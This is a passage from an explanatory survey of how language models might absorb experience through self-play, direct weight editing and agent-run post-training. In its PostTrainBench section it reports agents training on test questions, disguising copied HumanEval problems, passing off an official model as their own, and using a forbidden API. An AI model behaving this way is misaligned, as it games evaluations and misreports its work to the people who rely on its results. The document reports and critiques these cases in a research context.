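Another penalty discouraged similar questions. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which scored 42.6% on mathematics before training. "Correct labels" is the share of the Solver's majority answers that a stronger model judged correct.

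| Round | Two copies: score | Two copies: correct labels | One shared model: score | One shared model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

The questions became harder, so the majority answers used as labels were wrong more often, but these errors cannot fully explain the decline. The 4-billion-weight model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct, whereas a 0.6-billion-weight model began to decline when 71% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduced the variety of the models' output.

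Much of the work in 2026 ties self-play more closely to something outside the model. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), optimisation software checks the answers, and a model with 8 billion weights outperformed GLM-5, a general model with 744 billion, on optimisation problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they invent. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) bases long tasks on sequences of actions the model has carried out, and rewards completing subtasks. In one environment, this reduced the share of attempts that earned no reward from 39% to 22%, and the results came close to those of reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. For work that no program can check, *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the other two roles, using preference pairs fixed in advance.

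### Patel's "dreaming" proposal

Patel proposes using this kind of practice to learn from one user's work. The inspiration is EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play by playing dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. After a session at work, a language model could similarly use a large amount of computation to write practice environments that resemble what it had encountered, try out strategies in them and train its weights on what worked. For the coding assistant, this might mean building a copy of the company's software in which the tests fail unless the database is running.

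Patel calls dreaming much more speculative than self-distillation, because the world is much harder to simulate than a game. People still have to work hard to build realistic copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail for training. A simulation the model builds can also contain its mistakes. If the model wrongly assumes that a database starts automatically, it may build an environment where that is true and become more confident in the error.

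Parts of the idea already exist. *SPADE* (2026) describes self-play in executable environments that the system generates. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPADE also stores its past environments to guide the design of new ones. Patel's version is more demanding because the environments would have to match a particular user's workplace.

### Where the new information comes from

An obvious objection to all this is that a model cannot learn anything new from its own output, because everything in that output came from its weights. For unfiltered output, the objection is largely correct. In the earlier database example, the model gave "database" a probability of 10%. Training on that token pushes its score up by 0.9, while training on any other token pushes it down by 0.1. If the model writes its own training text, it picks "database" 10% of the time, so:

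average push = 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

The same is true of every other token. On average, training leaves the model unchanged, and any change comes from which tokens it happened to sample.

A verifier breaks this balance. If software runs each attempt and keeps only those that work, every remaining example raises the probability of "database". The information about which of the model's attempts were right comes from the test. An environment can also provide more detail than pass or fail, such as an error message that names the missing database. In SEAL, the facts come from the source passage, and the self-edit only puts them into a form that is easier to learn.

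Computation can improve a model even without new outside information. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75% of the time, so training on majority answers can improve the model. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, and training will reinforce the mistakes. This can happen in R-Zero as its questions become harder.

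In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that a model can learn something useful from computation. They trained a model from scratch on the output of computer programs, using self-play to search for programs whose output was worth learning from. Neither the generator nor the learner trained on any natural data, yet the learner's prediction error on several natural datasets fell predictably as the team used more computation. Patterns that arise in computation must therefore overlap with patterns in real data. But a model can't learn from computation alone that one company's tests need a certain database, and has to get that fact from a log, a document or a failed test.

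*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play stalls when successive rounds stop adding information the model can learn. It recommends that systems seek outside information and gain capacity as they improve.

### Model collapse

Without a filter or fresh data, chance errors build up from one model to the next. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that successive models trained on their predecessors' output lose the rare parts of the original data first, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose 1% of texts mention a rare fact, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If its successor trains on 100 of its texts, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the 100th power) that none mentions the fact, in which case the successor cannot pass it on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes further errors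 to the limits of what a network can represent and to imperfect training.

In April 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to an early version of this work by arguing that developers can avoid collapse if they add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. In the example, if developers keep the 100 original texts, one of which mentions the fact, the fact can never disappear from the data. But after nine rounds that each add 100 synthetic texts, the original mention may be the only one in 1,000 texts.

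Later work has qualified this reply. According to the summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that remains and how the dataset grows, so keeping the real data prevents collapse only under certain conditions. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies a type of model often used for images, cites results in which a little synthetic data does significant harm in some settings and helps in others.

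Filtering can also speed up collapse if the selection is biased, according to a 2026 finding cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*. Self-play is exposed to this risk because it depends on selection. A test that checks whether code works is a fairly safe filter, but a majority vote tends to remove unusual answers, including correct ones. The damage may be hard to notice, because *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that language models can remain fluent while losing facts. Developers therefore need to test for rare knowledge directly.

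*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a cautious way to train repeatedly on synthetic data. In each round, software generates many candidate questions and selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and a strong, verified labeller supplies the answers. The next model is trained from the same base model, not the previous round's model, on all the verified data so far, including the initial set. A developer could update a deployed assistant the same way, by keeping its verified lessons and retraining from the original weights each time. This would take more computation as the lessons accumulated, but damage to one version's weights would not carry over directly to the next.

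## Models that edit weights directly, without training

In SEAL, the model writes its own training data, but a gradient-based algorithm still computes the new weights. In November 2026, several research groups tried having a language model edit a network's weights directly. The language model reads some of the weights, studies how the network fails, diagnoses the problem and writes new values, usually with a few lines of code. It then runs the edited network on practice problems to see whether the change helped.

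Editing weights directly needs no gradients or optimiser, only the ability to run the network and change its weights. But without a gradient, the editor has no separate slope for each weight. A practice test evaluates only the whole edit, so the editor has to work out which of millions or billions of weights to change.

### GPT-6 Astra repairs a smaller model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post of 2 November, gave the approach its name. The MIT team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 800 million weights and is known to often repeat the same reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra edited 0.016% of those weights, and the smaller model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

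According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra worked in Python and could run the small model up to 50 times on practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to a signal from the feed-forward parts of two layers and weakened that signal by changing 131,072 weights. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The Russian business publication Инк (2026) reports that the session lasted about 20.3 hours.

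Astra wrote four pairs of texts to compare looping and normal reasoning, measured which weights contributed to the loops, and tried reducing those weights. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a competent researcher would have done the same. He expects normal training to remain the best way to update a model, much as programmers still change source code and recompile it instead of editing the compiled program. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training included similar experiments by people. Neither objection casts doubt on the repair itself. For absorbing experience, whether software can make such edits cheaply and reliably matters more than whether a person could have made them.

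The post also describes Astra examining small networks' weights to identify what the networks do, and writing game-playing networks from scratch. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of its eight experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

### A model edits itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested whether a model could edit its own weights without a stronger model as editor. They mainly tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. At the start of a session, the model answered 256 practice problems in mathematics and received the graded answers. It then took one action at a time. It could run code that read or replaced its weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, or inspect its internal states on chosen texts.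 Each session allowed 20 runs of the model and 200 runs of code. The edits affected only the version under test, so the model making them stayed the same throughout.

In one session, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the practice answers ran out of space, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long. It compared its internal states on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u. A direction is a pattern across the numbers that a layer writes into the internal state. To weaken it, the model changed a weight matrix W as follows:

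new W = W − α u uᵀ W

Here u has length 1, and α is the fraction of the pattern to remove. Suppose a layer outputs (5, 0) before the edit and u is (0.6, 0.8). That output contains 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 units of the pattern. With α = 0.05, the edited layer outputs (4.91, −0.12), which contains 2.85 units. With α = 1, it outputs (3.2, −2.4), which contains none.

The model first edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but these edits usually made it worse. It then removed 5% of the direction from two matrices in layer 8, and submitted this edit after it did better in all three tests. On 490 problems not used in any session, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

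Detecting a gain this small is difficult, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Fan and colleagues therefore used a paired test, in which the original and edited models answer the same m problems, n times each, with the same random seeds. For each problem i:

dᵢ = (correct answers with the edit − correct answers without it) / n

estimated gain = (d₁ + … + dₘ) / m

standard error = √[ sum of (dᵢ − estimated gain)² / (m × (m − 1)) ]

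Suppose the test has four problems with two answers each. The edited model gets one more answer right on two problems and does equally well on the others. The values of d are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the estimated gain is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. Four problems are too few to rule out luck. Pairing helps because each problem's difficulty affects both models and largely cancels out.

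### Eight separate sessions

The largest gains came from a second series of sessions, which added a check. The software withheld 300 practice problems from the model. If the model had kept an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 of these problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The team reports all of the first eight sessions, which differed only in their random seeds.

| Session | Edit | Decision | Accuracy on 490 unseen problems |
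|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised a bias by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed and strengthened one direction in layer 63 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept after the model's own tests | Withdrew | – |
| 5 and 6 | Changed how fast some layers' memory fades | Withdrew after the extra check | – |
| 8 | Raised the same bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | Submitted | 63.8% |

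The first session's gain is too small to distinguish from chance, but the gains in sessions 2 and 8 are clear. According to the model, raising the bias makes these layers' compressed memory of earlier text fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions and submitted edits in the other three. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of "the model in use" only rose, but each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If session 8 had come first, the later submissions would have lowered accuracy. Three independent results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six.

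### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. About 90% of its code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and solved nothing in any of its 17 paired tests, but withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show whether an edit did harm. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

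The team concludes that the ability emerges as models get larger. The evidence is weak, because each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights. The 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit in the session that had the same answer limit as the smaller models' sessions. Its successful sessions used shorter answers, which left time for more tests.

The difference between model sizes was clearer when the models had to repair a damaged copy of themselves. The team overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights, which reduced accuracy to zero. The undamaged model edited the copy and was told only that some of its values were corrupt. The 27-billion-weight model found a matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times its median, compared with at most 162 times in the others it checked. It limited extreme values in that matrix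 and, unnecessarily, in 19 others.

The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 unseen problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Applying the change to only the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55.0%. The repair also raised accuracy on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the session had used only text. None of the smaller models repaired its copy. The fault was unusually easy to detect once a model looked for extreme values, and noise 60 times the normal spread had barely affected accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could find a subtler fault.

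### Edits that accumulate

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds each new edit on the successful edits before it. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired, both proposed the edits and solved the problems. It received a list of 318 weight matrices and vectors, picked one or two, read a sample of their values and some statistics, and proposed a change, such as multiplying a block of numbers. Software tested each change on two batches of practice questions and kept it if the total number of correct answers rose by enough and did not fall in either batch. The edited model then proposed the next change.

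For each setting, the table shows the test accuracy of the run that had gained the most on separate validation questions. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. The continued runs started with a shuffled list and then switched to an ordered one. The last three rows show single edits to the original model.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Self-editing, list in random order | 31.9% | 17.3% |
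| Random search with the same number of edits | 32.8% | No improvement |
| Self-editing, list ordered by layer | 61.0% | 24.2% |
| Continued self-editing | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Astra's stronger edit | 66.9% | 49.5% |
| Astra's simpler edit | 22.0% | 13.8% |
| Best single random edit | 22.3% | 14.0% |

The model largely edited whatever came first in the list. When the list was in layer order, 62% of valid edits went to the first layer, compared with 2.9% when it was shuffled. The first layer happened to contain 16 numbers that control how fast its memory fades. In the best GSM8K run without continuation, the model read the average of these numbers, −1.979, added it to each of them, and multiplied another group of weights in the same layer by it. The model said it was undoing an earlier multiplication by that number, which would have required dividing by it.

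Random search matched self-editing on GSM8K but needed about 70% more edits to find any improvement on MATH-500, where it reached 13.6%. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance in the shuffled setting. Ling and colleagues did not run random search in the ordered setting, which produced the highest scores, so random search might score well there too. The ordered setting also used more practice questions and required a larger gain, so the order of the list cannot explain the whole difference in scores.

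The best runs also overstate the typical gains. Runs the team chose in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500 in the ordered setting. When the team continued editing its best models, typical runs soon stalled, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4% on MATH-500. Gains can accumulate, but the model didn't get better at editing as it got better at mathematics, since an editor frozen at the original weights did about as well on average.

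The smallest model in Fan and colleagues' experiment was more than twice this size and made no edits. Much of the difference came from software that put each proposal into a valid format and rejected changes that failed the practice test. A small model can benefit from direct editing if something else judges its edits, at least when it has a fault as easy to reduce as this one.

### New knowledge or the removal of a fault

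The edits meet the first part of the absorption test because the model's graded attempts count as experience, the changes remain in the weights, and accuracy improves on new problems. Evidence on the second part is limited. Astra's edit improved instruction-following, but Fan's and Ling's teams tested the self-edits only on mathematics, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed.

The edits to the small Qwen model mostly fixed its failure to finish answers. Ling and colleagues found that the original model left about 90% of its answers unfinished, and that almost every answer an edit corrected was one of these. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck, but raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. A Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), explains that Gemma's ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra had no single local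 cause to edit.

Less repetition explains only part of the 27-billion-weight model's 6.6-point accuracy gain on the unseen problems. Strict loops ended 5.6% of its original answers, so eliminating every loop could have added at most 5.6 points. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, slightly more than accuracy rose. The edit probably helped the model finish reasoning it could already do, whether or not it was looping.

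Engineers could check this by removing the obstacle without changing the weights. They could give the original model a much higher token limit and add software that detects repetition and asks for a final answer. If the original model then solved the same problems as the edited one, the edit would have removed a fault, but if it still missed some of them after hundreds of attempts under these conditions, the edit would have done more than remove a fault.

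A test of new knowledge would use a fact the model could not have known, such as the rule that one company's tests need a certain database. The editor would read the logs and write this fact into the weights, and the edited model would attempt new tasks with an empty context. The original model could not work out the fact by thinking longer. A second set of edits, based on unrelated logs, would show whether the fact itself caused the improvement.

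*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) comes closest to this. Four frontier models wrote the effect of a few examples into the weights of weaker models, which then had to do the task with nothing in the prompt. Across six tasks, most of the edits were as accurate as giving the model the examples in context or fine-tuning it on them. When the editors could use only the given examples, only the strongest editor did about as well. The edits also worked less well when the wording changed. The method resembles context distillation without the training, but the examples may mainly trigger skills the model already has, so it is unclear whether an edit can teach it new facts.

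Other tests suggest that direct editing is not yet dependable. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave models 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. Frontier models could read small networks and write working controllers, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. A model that can't tell them apart could spend hours on a lesson that no small edit can store. Even the successful series by Fan and colleagues allowed up to three hours per session and produced two clear improvements in eight attempts. That would be a slow way to absorb many small lessons each day.

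## Automating post-training

Instead of editing weights directly, an AI agent can take over the engineers' work and train the model in the usual way. For the coding assistant that forgets to start the database, that work has six steps:

1. Find the weakness, by reading the logs and noticing that the tests keep failing for the same reason.
2. Build training data or a practice environment, such as a copy of the company's software with the database switched off.
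3. Choose a method, such as supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and its settings.
4. Launch the training run and watch it for crashes or falling scores.
5. Evaluate the new version on fresh tasks and on unrelated ones.
6. Release the new version or discard it.

Agents now do some of this work, and they are much better at monitoring training runs than at preparing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own research, estimates how often agents complete tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A Russian news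 article on the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a rate of 29% for building training and evaluation environments. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they may change if researchers hand over harder work.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to deploy a system, and they rarely use agents for high-level planning.

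Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Using internal records such as Slack messages, Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is the share of delegated tasks completed without help.

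### What the process can remember

Post-training turns experience into a lasting change when one model's failures become training data for the next version. Cursor already does this in a five-hour cycle, training on users' reactions.

An agent that trains a model also gains experience of its own. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to train small models. In one logged attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights, to write Python functions. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, would have taken almost 15 hours and timed out after nearly six. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing-file problem that had stopped the evaluation, and the model solved 28.7% of the test problems. A final run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

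The agent had learned to estimate how long a run would take before starting it. But that lesson was only in its context, so the next agent could lose six hours in the same way. Developers could save the lesson in a file, build a time estimate into the agent's tools, or train the agent on the log. Some systems start with such knowledge built in. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes one called AutoTrainess, which gives an agent structured interfaces that incorporate human training expertise.

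"AI is automating post-training" can mean that agents can run a known training recipe, that they can improve it, or that the improvements compound, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next. The evidence is much stronger for running a recipe than for the other two.

### Running a recipe

PostTrainBench is the most direct public test of whether agents can run a post-training recipe. Each agent receives a base model, which has had little or no post-training, and one benchmark to improve it on. The agent has ten hours on a single H100 chip and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. The test pairs each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with each of seven benchmarks, giving 28 combinations. Agents may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

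The overall score is a weighted average. A benchmark's weight is proportional to:

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official models are the versions post-trained by their developers. They score 27.5 points higher than the base models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 83.5 points higher on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

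The best agent in the March 2026 paper was Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows its results, averaged over the four base models. "With examples" means the prompt for the untrained model included a few solved examples.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
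| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench (medical dialogue) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average score by training them, but putting examples in the prompt provided most of that benefit without training. The agent's whole lead over the base models with examples came from the function-calling benchmark. Without it, the weighted averages would be 18.9% for the agent's models and 19.4% for the base models with examples. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, which a few examples or a little fine-tuning can correct. Training makes the correction last after the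 examples are gone, so it counts as absorption, but the lesson absorbed is fairly simple.

Agents beat the official models in three cases. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version. On GPQA, an agent-trained Gemma scored 33% and Google's version scored 31%, a gap that could be due to chance, since the test has only 448 questions. The official models also have to handle conversation, many languages and safety, whereas the agents trained for one benchmark at a time. PostTrainBench doesn't measure what each model lost, so it covers only the first half of the absorption test.

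The agents rarely experimented with methods. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning (Opus 4.6 in 3% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 in 33%), always after an initial round of fine-tuning. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings, and many stopped long before the ten hours were up.

The ICML 2026 conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a higher top score for agents, 27.9%, but this is still far below the official models' 51.1%. The agents it tested are now several generations old. *TrainExplorer* uses the same benchmark to compare newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with systems built specifically for post-training.

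### Agents that trained on the test

Rank and colleagues used another language model to check each run for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. In the later evaluations, this checker raised 23 flags for contamination with test data across five agents. Opus 4.6 had the most, with 12 in 84 runs.

Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data, with a code comment giving overfitting as the purpose. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into supposedly synthetic data and in one case changed the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

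GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which prohibited generating training data with OpenAI's API. About two and a half hours into a run, it wrote that this was not allowed, but it used the API to generate data after more than four hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of its context by then, so the violation may not have been deliberate.

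The same agent often trained on BFCL's test questions, apparently because the public dataset labels them "train". This is a reason for caution about its 89% score on that benchmark. The checker presumably did not flag this run, since flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can miss violations.

They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the best agent had the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with 21.6% and had no flags, so differences between developers' models may matter more than capability.

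One kind of violation closely resembles legitimate post-training. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data for those failures. Training on failures is how a model absorbs experience in post-training, and it would have been acceptable if the failures had come from a separate set of practice questions. Because they came from the test itself, a higher score was no longer evidence that the model could handle new questions. An agent that controls both training and evaluation can therefore report that a model has absorbed a lesson when it has only memorised the answers.

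### Changing the software and the weights

An agent's performance depends on both the model's weights and the software around the model. This software, often called a harness, includes the prompts, the tools, the rules for retrying after an error and the code that extracts the final answer. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can change both the harness and the weights, and measures how much the weight updates add.

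Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the first version of the harness, and gpt-oss-120b uses it to attempt the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also serves as the Feedback-Agent, which reads the complete log of those attempts and decides whether to rewrite the harness or train a rank-32 LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b. If it decides to train, it picks the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The team tested SIA on three tasks: identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases from 191 possibilities, writing a fast program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures, and correcting missing values in measurements of gene activity. In each case, the Feedback-Agent changed the harness until progress stalled and then updated the weights.

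| Task | First harness | Best harness | Harness and weight updates | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Fast program (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Gene activity (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Most attempts at the fast program failed to compile or ran slowly. The Feedback-Agent chose a method that weights each attempt in proportion to exp(reward / β), where a smaller β favours the best attempts more strongly. If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 1 and β is 0.5, the best one gets about 70% of the total weight, so training concentrates on the rare success.

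The weight updates added 20.1 points of accuracy on the criminal charges and made the program 12 times faster. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the updates put knowledge into the model that no change to the harness could provide, but their results on the gene task don't support this. There, the gain came with two lines of code that round the corrected values to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Reinforcement learning found this step when the Feedback-Agent's rewrites had not, but anyone could now add the two lines to the harness without changing the weights.

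The 70.1% result for criminal charges has a more serious problem, because it measures performance on cases that had already guided the training. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote classification programs, and software scored them on the test cases. PostTrainBench's rules would forbid this, and the score could be lower on new cases.

Reinforcement learning also gave the model many more attempts, so some of the gain, especially for the fast program, may come from trying more often and keeping the best result. The team could have separated this effect from that of training by giving the untrained model the best harness and the same number of attempts. Each adapter also trained for a single task, so the results don't show whether an adapter would help with a different program or harm unrelated abilities. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness and the weights both adapt to the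 same fixed scoring program, which can lead to solutions that score well but fail when conditions change.

### Improving the recipe

SIA chose a different algorithm for each task, all from earlier research. Choosing well among known methods improves on a fixed recipe, but it is a smaller step than inventing a better method. The architecture searches described earlier did produce new designs, though the gains were small and came in small networks.

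According to the Russian article, OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety said that people came up with all the main ideas and AI models helped implement them. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

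Agents' research judgment seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is an important part of research, but people had started these sessions and chosen the questions.

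### Whether the improvement compounds

Suppose a developer needs 12 months to produce each new generation of models. If agents double the speed of the work and their contribution then stays constant, every later generation takes 6 months. If each generation also cuts the time needed for the next by a third, successive generations take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months. Only the second pattern is compounding, and a single measurement showing doubled speed can't distinguish between the two.

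The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data over 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main measurement behind this was that scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

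METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers rather than working autonomously.

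Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate for some tasks, the overall gain could be much smaller. If agents made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, all the work together would take 0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, so the overall speed would only double. Any further gain would depend mostly on automating the remaining 45%.

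The estimate of doubled speed has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which co-founder Sam McCandlish says the evidence could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

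OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of a similar index. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for frontier models since late 2024, though the periods and the versions of the index differ.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than compounding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, a steeper one for models trained to reason at length and a flatter one for the rest. This suggests that much of the acceleration came from a new kind of model. The analysis does not use Anthropic's internal data, so it does not rule out METR's explanation for the past year.

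In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the METR report as a sign that compounding is close. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

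A direct test of whether automated post-training compounds would have an agent post-train a model, use that model as the agent for the next round, and keep the compute and human help constant. If the process compounds, each agent should do the job better than the one before. Neither PostTrainBench nor SIA ran this test, since the models trained in PostTrainBench never became agents and SIA's Feedback-Agent did not change while it improved another model. The self-editing experiment with Qwen3.5-0.8B came closer, but the model got no better at editing.

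## Notes outside the model compared with changes inside it

A company could keep a file with an instruction to start the database before running the tests, instead of changing its coding assistant. The file doesn't count as absorbed experience, but if the tests run every morning, the company may not care where the lesson is stored. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* counts storage outside the model as a form of continual learning, alongside learning within a session and learning in the weights. The dispute is over whether such storage is enough.

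### Patel's case for changing the weights

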